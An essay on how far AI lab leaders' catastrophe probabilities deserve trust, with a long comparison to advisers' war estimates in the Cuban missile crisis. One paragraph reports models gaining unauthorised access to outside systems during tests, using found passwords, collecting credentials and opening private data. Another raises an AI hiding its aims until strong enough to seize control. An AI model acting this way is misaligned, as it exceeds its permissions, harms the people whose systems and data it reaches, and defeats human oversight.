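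Amodei gave 10–20% in July 2023 and 10–25% in June 2026. In the three years between, he could see every new Claude model before the public did. The midpoint of his range rose from 15% to 17.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. A listener who started at 2% and raised their odds only by that factor would move to 2.4%.

A forecaster who is learning a lot should expect to move more than this. The quantity p(1 − p) is a standard measure of how uncertain a probability p leaves someone. For a well-calibrated forecaster,

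average squared change in p = average fall in p(1 − p).

At a probability of 15%, the uncertainty, measured by the variance p(1 − p), is 0.1275. If three years of inside access had resolved a tenth of that uncertainty, the estimate would typically have changed by the square root of 0.01275, or about 11 percentage points. A change of 2.5 points is typical of someone who has resolved only about 0.5% of it.

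The test has weaknesses. An estimate of "maybe 10% or 20%" is too rough to be read to the nearest 2.5 points, and in 2025 Amodei gave 25%, the top of his later range. Bad news about capabilities may have cancelled out good news about alignment. He had also spent years inside AI companies by 2023, so the comparison misses whatever he learned before then. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but if he had always expected the danger to arrive, he could say that without raising his overall estimate. Still, if private evidence since 2023 had pointed strongly in either direction, his number would probably have changed noticeably.

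Alexander's other main argument supports the same conclusion. He cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He concludes that lab staff are no more alarmed than people with nothing to sell. If he is right, people who have seen unreleased models give roughly the same answers as people who haven't, so it is hard to say what that access adds.

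### Shared fears and shared beliefs

Dread was part of office life at Anthropic long before the models that alarm people today. The journalist Kevin Roose spent time there in 2023 and found it "a dominant theme". In a passage that Willison reproduced on his blog, Roose said he felt like a food writer at a fashionable restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Anthropic's staff may know something about the dangers, but people who hear the same fears every day at work will also tend to make the same mistakes.

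In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) calls the leaders of the field "zealous ideologues with high IQs" who know little of the world outside San Francisco's AI industry. Much of this is abuse, but he has one good piece of evidence. In 2019, Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought that GPT-2, a language model that is weak by current standards, was too dangerous to release. They feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news, and were not predicting extinction. Even so, warnings from people who raise the alarm over weak and strong models alike are little help in telling which models are dangerous.

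Newport, a computer scientist, suspects that people at the labs keep building systems that frighten them because of a belief closer to religion, though he says this is a guess. He borrows Adam Becker's phrase "technological salvation ideology" for the belief, which holds that superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. The two figures Amodei gave in 2025 fit this explanation surprisingly well, since they left no room for an outcome in between. But they came from a single spoken answer, and Amodei has himself complained about worried people who use language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

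Newport's technical objection deserves more attention. An AI agent is an ordinary computer program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and records the result. Millions of programmers use such agents every day, and he notes that OpenAI recently scanned records of tens of millions of interactions with coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. He thinks Hubinger's warning really concerns a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and a model stripped of its guardrails, face few or no checks, and run for days without supervision. Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these at almost no cost to their projected revenue. If so, most of the danger comes from a choice that a few companies could easily reverse, and a figure like Hubinger's is largely an estimate of how likely they are to persist with it.

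This argument has two problems. First, Hubinger wrote about superintelligence, and Newport does not believe that agents driven by language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he may have replaced Hubinger's fear with a smaller one. Second, stopping looks expensive. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

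Forlini and the journalist Taylor Lorenz both complained that Coxon gave no specifics, and that complaint also bears on culture. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, was more generous in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think, but said that some of Coxon's claims were outside his expertise. Coxon's testimony is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

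Outsiders can judge specific incidents without taking anyone's beliefs on trust, and the prospectus describes some. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reported. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened a person's private information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) also quotes the company's warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". An outsider could reasonably become more worried after learning this. But getting from these incidents to a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe takes a long chain of further judgments,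 for which the outsider must again rely on the same small community.

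## The case for giving the numbers no weight

Some critics think a lab leader's stated probability doesn't measure the risk even roughly, which would make it pointless to adjust the number up or down. Their most developed argument is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They want people to treat probabilities of extinction from AI the same way, however eminent the speaker.

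Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in public policy. They accept that a person can in principle give a probability for a unique event, and they think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But a government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to those who lose by it, such as companies that build on freely released models. If it relies on a probability, it has to explain where the probability came from. It could point to past frequencies, a model of how the event would happen, or the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for AI.

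### Frequencies, models and track records

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but forecasters could still have treated it as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

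A good model can make up for missing frequencies. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent model for an AI catastrophe. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it must match the brain's, but this doesn't help estimate whether people could control such an AI.

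*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes an attempt to learn about large AI disasters from smaller, observable ones, as people do with asteroids. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Tetlock, AI forecasters give probabilities for disasters of increasing size, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population. Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones is much less reliable for AI than for asteroids, because large and small asteroid impacts involve the same physics. An AI system that wanted control might behave well until it was strong enough to win, in which case there would be no smaller attempts to count.

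Without frequencies or a model, forecasters can only ask people to trust their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted an alien landing, because the skill probably wouldn't carry over. They also argue that a good record on common events can hide terrible judgment about rare ones. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

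G's record would look almost perfect. Write ε for G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events have true probabilities low enough for the floor to matter. On those events, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking forecasts, is roughly proportional to ε, so over all events it is proportional to ε². Luck makes average scores vary by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, N. For the advantage to stand out from luck, N has to be on the order of

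1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million.

Under another common measure, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

That goes too far, because the result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. A tester who suspected G could ask only about rare events. If G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 one-in-a-million risks, G would expect about three to happen. Almost certainly none would, which would be enough to reject G's forecasts with 95% confidence. Lab leaders' figures are much higher than 1%, so fewer questions are needed to test them. If someone gave a 20% chance to each of 14 separate dangers and none happened, that would already be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration. So people can test whether a forecaster is prone to false alarms. The harder objection to answer is that a good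 record on other dangers might not carry over to AI.

### Hinton's "wild guess"

Geoffrey Hinton largely agrees with the critics about the quality of the numbers, including his own. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", and he has called the estimates a "gut feeling" (Axios). When an interviewer asked him for a figure in March 2023, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). He has since become more willing to name one. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he says the chance that AI takes control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, then offers 10% to 20% as another wild guess.

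In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. As a comparison, he said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning (字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026)).

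On this account, a listener who hears Hinton's estimate shouldn't move their own to 10% or 20%, but should conclude only that a leading expert considers the danger serious. The number conveys even that poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

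### Ranges in place of single figures

A forecaster can give a range as a middle option between accepting a single number and refusing all numbers. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. His example is someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

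At least one face has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6. Lohn calls this lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Two faces are certainly blank, so the chance is at most 4/6. He calls this upper figure Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. A person asked for one number might answer 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have stars. But 1/3 is also the answer for a die with all six faces visible and two stars. Someone who had to bet on the next roll could treat the two dice alike, but if they could first turn over another face of the half-hidden die, they should, because that might change the estimate a lot.

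Lohn divides an expert's judgment about AI into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which together add up to one. Suppose an expert says 20%, and a listener considers the expert only 30% reliable. The listener multiplies the 20% for catastrophe and the 80% against it by 0.3, which gives 0.06 and 0.24 and leaves 0.70 as ignorance. The probability of catastrophe then ranges from 6%, if none of the unknown part turns out to favour catastrophe, to 76%, if all of it does.

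A stated 20% can produce very different ranges, depending on what the expert meant and how much the listener trusts the estimate. The last row below uses a reading that Lohn gives for an estimate of 25%, applied here to 20%.

| Reading of a stated 20% | For | Against | Ignorance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert knows everything relevant | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% |
| The listener trusts the expert 30% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 6–76% |
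| The expert has some evidence for and none against | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 20–100% |
| The expert knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.1–99.6% |

When a listener combines several people's probabilities, the result depends on whether the remainder of each one represents evidence against catastrophe or ignorance. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who say 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, a standard combination rule gives about 4%, lower than either expert's figure. If they are ignorance, the same rule gives a range of 32% to 100%. Lists of lab leaders' probabilities don't include the information needed to choose between these results.

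Lohn's method shows how much is unknown but can't reduce it. The 30% reliability is also a guess, and he concedes that his measures, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". A range of 6–76% also gives a government little help, since ministers can cite whichever end supports the view they already hold. His practical advice is more useful than the arithmetic. He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against.

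### Replies to the argument

One reply is that nobody can avoid judging the size of the risk. Suppose a restriction on AI development would cost 1% as much as a catastrophe and halve the risk of one. The restriction is worth having if the risk is above 2%, so a government that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the risk were lower. People who distrust the numbers make such judgments too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Axios that any estimate is a wild guess, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

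This reply works against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and those policies don't require a number. But they also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. The first reader to comment under the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the uncertainty applies in both directions. They can answer that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof, but that principle is about government power and doesn't help establish how dangerous AI is. The reply also doesn't show that a lab leader's number is any good, so a government that needs an estimate could still have no reason to use Amodei's.

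Much less precise probabilities can justify cheap precautions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average (Gowers 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). The 0.1% is at least as hard to justify as anybody's p(doom), but even a cut of one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, which could easily justify a small institute. The same reasoning is dangerous when the policy is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is, because it lets large enough stakes justify almost any sacrifice on almost no evidence.

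Hinton's position suggests another reply, that a vague estimate can still rule out a negligible risk. He told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable", though "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford). In the same interview he called it silly to say the risk was only 1% (凤凰网科技, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, 2026). These statements are consistent, since a person may be unable to choose between 5% and 50% yet be confident that one in a million is too low.

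How well this reply works depends on what counts as negligible. A takeover still requires overwhelming capability, unintended goals and a failure to stop the system. Anyone who puts the overall chance below one in a million must put at least one of these three steps below 1%, given the steps before it. Few people could defend that much confidence. But a sceptic can get below 1% overall by putting each step at about 21%, which is much easier to defend. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with unusually accurate records typically put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the takeover Hinton has in mind, but the estimate shows that careful people do give figures he would call silly. The reply therefore rules out treating the risk like an alien invasion, but it can't establish that the chance is 10%, or even 1%.

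A third reply is that insurers and governments often act on expert judgment without data on how often similar events happen. Insurers cover new kinds of rocket, and governments decide on military operations after hearing analysts' opinions about a single case. This is true, but it mostly misses the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can do well on political events. Insurers can also charge more when they are uncertain, cap their payouts, spread their risk over many contracts and learn from their losses. A government facing a possible war has none of these protections, so it is a better comparison for AI catastrophe, and historians can check the quality of the judgments that such governments received.

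The argument's main weakness, as advice to an individual listener, is that unreliable evidence can still deserve some weight. In the earlier example, lab leaders would voice alarm 60% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. A listener might think there is only a 30% chance that their alarm depends on the danger this much, and a 70% chance that they would voice it 20% of the time either way. The probability of hearing alarm is then 32% if the danger is real (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%) and 20% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which would raise a 5% estimate to about 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody should move to 25% merely because Amodei said 25%, but giving the alarm no weight at all requires near-certainty that lab leaders' worries are unrelated to the danger, which they have not established.

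### Narayanan and Kapoor's position in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusion has changed little, but they now defend it mainly on other grounds. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They wrote that precaution is sometimes warranted, but that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially when less restrictive measures are available. They prefer resilience, or spreading defences across society. They argue that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle strategy, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the best models within months. This argument would hold even if forecasters' probabilities were much better.

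By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were taking one route to catastrophe more seriously than a reader of the 2024 essay might expect. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, how close AI is to automating AI research. They still want resilience at the centre of policy, and none of their four theses depends on a probability of extinction. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents pass, outsiders will be able to inspect the evidence about one of the steps towards catastrophe themselves, without relying on a lab leader's gut feeling.

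## The Cuban missile crisis: the odds insiders gave and what the archives showed

The men who advised President John F. Kennedy in October 1962 saw the best intelligence the United States had, and a wrong decision could have killed a hundred million people or more. Several of them later said how likely they had thought war was. Declassified tapes, Soviet documents and reunions of veterans from both sides have since revealed much of what the advisers did not know, so historians can compare their estimates with the facts.

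On October 14, an American U-2 spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. Kennedy and a group of senior advisers, known as ExComm, debated in secret for a week. On October 22, he announced the discovery on television, along with a naval blockade to stop more weapons reaching the island. Four days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested in a private letter that he could withdraw if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On October 27, he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The same day, a missile battery in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia. That evening, Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On October 28, Khrushchev announced that the missiles would leave Cuba.

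### What Kennedy's odds referred to

The best-known estimate is Kennedy's own, "between one out of three and even". It comes from *Kennedy*, a 1965 biography by his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, who took part in ExComm's meetings. Welch and Blight (1987) write in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that, according to Sorensen, Kennedy confessed after the crisis that he had believed these were the odds of the Soviets going to war. The estimate is therefore a recollection, made once the danger was over. Kennedy had died by the time it appeared in print, so nobody could ask him what he meant by war.

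Later writers have blurred these details. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) describes the figure as Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war "at one stage". The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians judging in hindsight. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, writes that Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war during the crisis itself, then uses the midpoint of his range, 41.7%, in a calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo's 70% estimate changed meaning in a similar way.

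### Four estimates from one room

Other members of ExComm remembered the danger very differently. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the odds of nuclear war at one in 100, according to a review published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. He added that such a risk could be very small and "still much too large for comfort". The Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* reported that he thought the risk was small because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do.

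*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) gives two more recollections. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wrote that he had feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night". C. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

| Participant | Estimate | Event | When he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | 33–50% | The Soviets go to war | After the crisis; published in 1965 |
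| Robert McNamara | Feared he would not live another week | Not stated, presumably nuclear war | 1986 |
| C. Douglas Dillon | No "real risk" | A nuclear exchange | 1987 |
| McGeorge Bundy | 1% | Nuclear war | Looking back, date not reported |

Bundy's 1% is odds of 1 to 99, while Kennedy's range is odds of 1 to 2 up to even. Kennedy's odds were therefore about 50 to 100 times as high as his adviser's, although the two men had sat in the same meetings and seen largely the same intelligence.

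Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates differ partly because they were for different events. Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at 33%, while Bundy put the chance of nuclear war at 1%. A war might have stayed conventional, but if both estimates were right, only about 3% of such wars would have become nuclear. That is hard to believe of two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons between them, so the two men must also have disagreed about the danger itself.

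Dillon's reasoning shows where such a disagreement could come from. He recalled that an attack on Cuba had looked increasingly necessary, so he did not expect a peaceful settlement any more than Kennedy did. Spy photographs could not show how the Soviets would respond to an attack, but he and two other hawks, Paul Nitze and General Maxwell Taylor, were confident that the Soviets would not respond with force, largely because the United States had far more nuclear weapons.

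All four men also knew, when they spoke, that there had been no war. Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play down the risk and sometimes to exaggerate it. Sorensen was writing an admiring book about Kennedy, whose achievement looked more impressive the closer the world had come to war. In the early 1980s McNamara and Bundy both thought President Ronald Reagan was taking too many risks with the Soviet Union, and they used the crisis to warn the public about those risks. That gave both men a motive to stress the danger. Bundy still said 1%, which is a reason to think he meant it, although a low figure also reflected well on decisions he had helped make.

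The recordings are better evidence of what people thought at the time than their later recollections. Kennedy taped the meetings in the Cabinet Room without telling most of those present. Welch and Blight compared the transcript for October 27 with what participants said later, and found the differences surprisingly large. Sorensen remembered a "rancorous" meeting that night, but whoever transcribed the tapes heard no rancour in that day's discussions. Dillon and McNamara recalled a clear majority for military action, yet the hawks hardly spoke. McNamara, who later insisted on avoiding any step that risked escalation, suggested an attack the next day to destroy the site that had shot down the U-2.

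In the transcript, someone speculates only once about how the fighting might grow into a major war with the Soviet Union. Welch and Blight take this as a sign that Kennedy and his closest advisers were confident of avoiding such a war. Bernstein, a historian who spent decades on the subject, sees it as a failure of thought. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, he argues that ExComm assumed organisations would not blunder and nobody would misunderstand or disobey an important order. On either view, it is odd that people who gave war a one-in-three chance spent so little time discussing how to fight or stop one.

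Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, according to Hellman's Stanford University teaching notes, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. But a person might take that precaution as readily at a 5% risk as at a 40% risk.

### Dangers that ExComm did not know about

On September 19, 1962, before the crisis began, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged in a joint estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had already accepted the Soviet offer of missiles that spring. At ExComm's first meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk admitted that "all of us" had not really believed the Soviets would go this far, according to a transcript posted by Dickinson College.

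One surprise can't prove that "unlikely" was a bad estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The government's response to the estimate is easier to criticise, because officials treated a small chance as if it were none. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviets against such a deployment, but Bundy couldn't remember anyone in September who thought it necessary to plan for the Soviets ignoring the warning. The New York Review of Books quotes Bundy as calling this "a failure of foresight".

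Even after American intelligence found the missiles, it badly underestimated what else was in Cuba. There were more than 40,000 Soviet troops, far more than it had thought, and over 100 nuclear weapons that Washington knew nothing about (New York Journal of Books review of Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon*). Many were tactical weapons, short-range arms for use against an invading army. Time reported Sorensen as saying that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had assured Kennedy there were no nuclear warheads on the island. Kennedy was right to doubt this, and a senior CIA official recalled that he began every daily briefing by asking whether the warheads were there, which the CIA could never tell him.

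Scholars learned of the tactical nuclear weapons only when veterans from both sides began to meet. They first heard of nine missiles, which Soviet commanders could supposedly fire without asking Moscow. That would have made an American invasion almost suicidal, and McNamara concluded that Soviet forces would "almost surely" have used nuclear weapons against the troops.

Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali later gained access to closed archives in Moscow and found that the Soviet defence ministry had drafted an order allowing General Issa Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The order needed two signatures, and the defence minister never added his. But Pliyev probably didn't need permission in practice. The weapons had no electronic locks, so he and several lower-ranking officers could have fired them anyway.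 "Almost surely" is therefore too strong, but the chance of a nuclear response was far higher than anyone in ExComm realised.

American officials also didn't know that each Soviet submarine near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and Americans found this out forty years later. During the crisis, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to signal the submarines to surface. On one submarine, B-59, where the temperature had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit, the captain reportedly thought that war had broken out and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo. Another officer, usually identified as Vasily Arkhipov, is said to have talked him out of using it.

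How close B-59 came to firing is disputed. The story depends heavily on the later memories of one man who was aboard, and other veterans of the mission have doubted it. Hellman's accounts also vary. His teaching notes describe the captains of two submarines considering a nuclear attack. In a later chapter (*Probabilistic Risk Assessment*), he mentions one captain who gave the order to arm the nuclear torpedo, adds the caution "if these reports are correct", and suggests a 25% chance of use because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. One disagreement between two people is a very weak basis for a probability. But the torpedo's existence is not in doubt, and ExComm never considered it.

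The advisers also did not know everything their own forces were doing. When the air force put its nuclear bombers and missiles on the highest alert short of war, General Thomas Power sent the order uncoded so that the Soviets could hear it. McNamara, then secretary of defense, learned of this at a conference in 1987.

### Evidence that war was less likely than it looked

Some of what was hidden in 1962 was not alarming. On October 27, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey, provided that the Soviets kept the arrangement secret. For about 25 years, the public believed that President Kennedy had refused that trade and forced Khrushchev to retreat. Robert Kennedy's diary described an explicit deal, but Sorensen later admitted removing the references to it when he edited the diary for publication as *Thirteen Days*.

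In 1987, Rusk revealed that Kennedy had prepared to go further. The president had asked him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official at Columbia University. On a signal from Washington, Cordier was to pass it to the UN secretary-general, who would propose a public exchange of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey as if it were his own idea. As far as Rusk knew, only he, Kennedy and Cordier were aware of the plan. The plan and the tapes, on which Kennedy keeps returning to the merits of a trade, convinced Welch and Blight that the odds of the United States going to war had been "next to zero".

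That is overconfident. Sorensen, who was there, thought it "highly speculative" to say that Kennedy would never have ordered an air strike. Early in the crisis, Kennedy had favoured bombing the missile sites, and his staff prepared a version of his television address announcing that the air force had bombed them. The Soviets might also have stalled over the trade while anti-aircraft fire made it harder to monitor the sites. Still, anyone who knew of the Cordier plan on October 27 should have thought a deliberate American attack much less likely than Dillon or the generals did.

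Khrushchev was also looking for a way out, and according to GantNews he was ready to give up within a few days but did not know how. When he and his colleagues expected an invasion, they first drafted instructions to Pliyev meant to prevent an accidental nuclear exchange. This evidence is harder to check than the American tapes. According to the National Security Archive's review, other scholars could see very few of the documents Fursenko and Naftali used, and the two gave little indication of the conditions of their access.

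Evidence of caution and evidence of hidden weapons affect different parts of the same calculation. For an invasion,

P(nuclear use through invasion) = P(invasion) × P(nuclear response given invasion).

An outsider in 1962 might have put the chance of an invasion at 30% and the chance that an invasion would bring a nuclear response at 5%, which multiply to 1.5%. After reading the archives, the same person might lower the first figure to 3%, because of the Cordier plan, and raise the second to 50%, because of the warheads. The product is still 1.5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how decades of discoveries could leave an estimate unchanged. The discoveries matter more for estimating the risk of accidents, such as the one B-59 might have caused, because those did not require Kennedy to choose war.

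### How little the peaceful outcome proves

The absence of war is only weak evidence that Bundy's estimate was better than Kennedy's, because peace was the more likely outcome on Bundy's estimate and at least as likely as war on Kennedy's.

Suppose a historian begins by giving equal weight to four possible probabilities of war: 1%, 10%, 33% and 50%. The average is about 24%. After a peaceful outcome, the historian applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each weight by the corresponding chance of peace, then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

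| Probability of war | Weight before | Chance of peace | Weight after peace | Weight after war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| 10% | 25% | 90% | 29% | 11% |
| 33% | 25% | 67% | 22% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 16% | 53% |

Without a war, the average probability of war falls only from 24% to 19%, and the 50% estimate keeps two-thirds of its original weight. A war would have been much stronger evidence, almost eliminating Bundy's figure and raising the average to 39%, but the historian might not have survived to use it. *One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) opens with an imaginary history of that war, in which about 200 million North Americans die.

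A peaceful outcome is about twice as likely if the chance of war is 1% than if it is 50%, so five comparable crises that all ended peacefully would favour the 1% estimate by about 30 to 1. It would take 32 such crises to favour 1% over 10% by 20 to 1.

Lundgren gets a larger drop from the same peaceful outcome. He averages Kennedy's 41.7% with Bundy's 1% for a starting probability of 21.3%, which falls to 11.5% after the crisis. The difference comes from his assumptions. He assumes that nuclear war required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion, and that a provocation would have led to nuclear war half the time. He can therefore learn from the absence of a provocation as well as the absence of a war. He also initially gives a lot of weight to the possibility that a provocation was nearly certain, and the peaceful outcome all but rules that out.

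But the crisis did include smaller provocations, such as the blockade and the downing of the U-2. Lundgren tries a version in which each of many such provocations carried a small risk. He assumes that all the other international crises of the Cold War were together as dangerous as the Cuban crisis, and calculates the risk for Cuba and the others combined. The result depends a good deal on how a nuclear war would have started. It is 14.3% if war needed a major provocation and 19.7% if minor ones could cause it.

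Near misses give evidence of risk that the final outcome does not. Hellman compares the crisis to a coin that wobbles on its edge before landing on tails. His example of how to use such evidence is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatalities until it crashed in July 2000 and looked like the safest plane in the world. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal accident began with a burst tyre and a punctured tank, so anyone who had studied the earlier failures could have seen the danger.

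The method works less well for Cuba. Engineers could count many flights and burst tyres, but the missile crisis happened only once, so Hellman has to guess how likely each incident was to lead to the next. He concludes from the near misses that such a crisis has a greater than 10% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. His guess is reasonable, but so is a lower one for somebody who thinks B-59's officers would always have calmed their captain.

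### Luck or caution

Many historians now think the world survived 1962 partly by luck. Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that governments overestimate their ability to manage nuclear crises, and he calls on scholars to study luck seriously. Sherwin's book on the crisis opens with a chapter on luck in history and then turns to the submarines, according to the contents listed by Barnes & Noble. In a 2008 report for the United States Institute of Peace, the journalist Michael Dobbs looks beyond the leaders' own actions for the real danger of war. McNamara came to a similar view and said that Khrushchev and Kennedy were "lucky as well as wise".

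Their best evidence is a list of events that neither leader controlled. Besides the submarine, Bernstein includes the test launch of an American long-range missile from California, which Soviet agents might have mistaken for the start of an attack. He also includes the nuclear-armed fighters that took off to help the U-2 lost over Siberia. He argues that any of these events could have escalated.

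Those who emphasise caution can cite both leaders' behaviour when things went wrong. Khrushchev agreed to keep his ships away from the blockade line when the UN secretary-general asked him to, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis saw "a new profile in courage" in how the two men acted. Bundy still thought the risk had been fairly small even after a conference in Moscow revealed how few long-range missiles the Soviets had possessed. He was defending his own record, but his explanation fits the archives well. As historians have learned more about Kennedy and Khrushchev, both men have appeared less willing to fight.

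The U-2 shot down over Cuba is a useful test because it was one of the feared accidents. Soviet officers fired without authority from Moscow and killed an American pilot. ExComm had expected to respond to such an attack by bombing the anti-aircraft site, but Kennedy postponed the decision and went back to discussing Turkey. His caution kept the accident from escalating, which is evidence against the view that any single mistake would have led to war. A nuclear torpedo that destroyed an American warship would have been a much harder test, and there is little reason to think Kennedy could have put off a response overnight.

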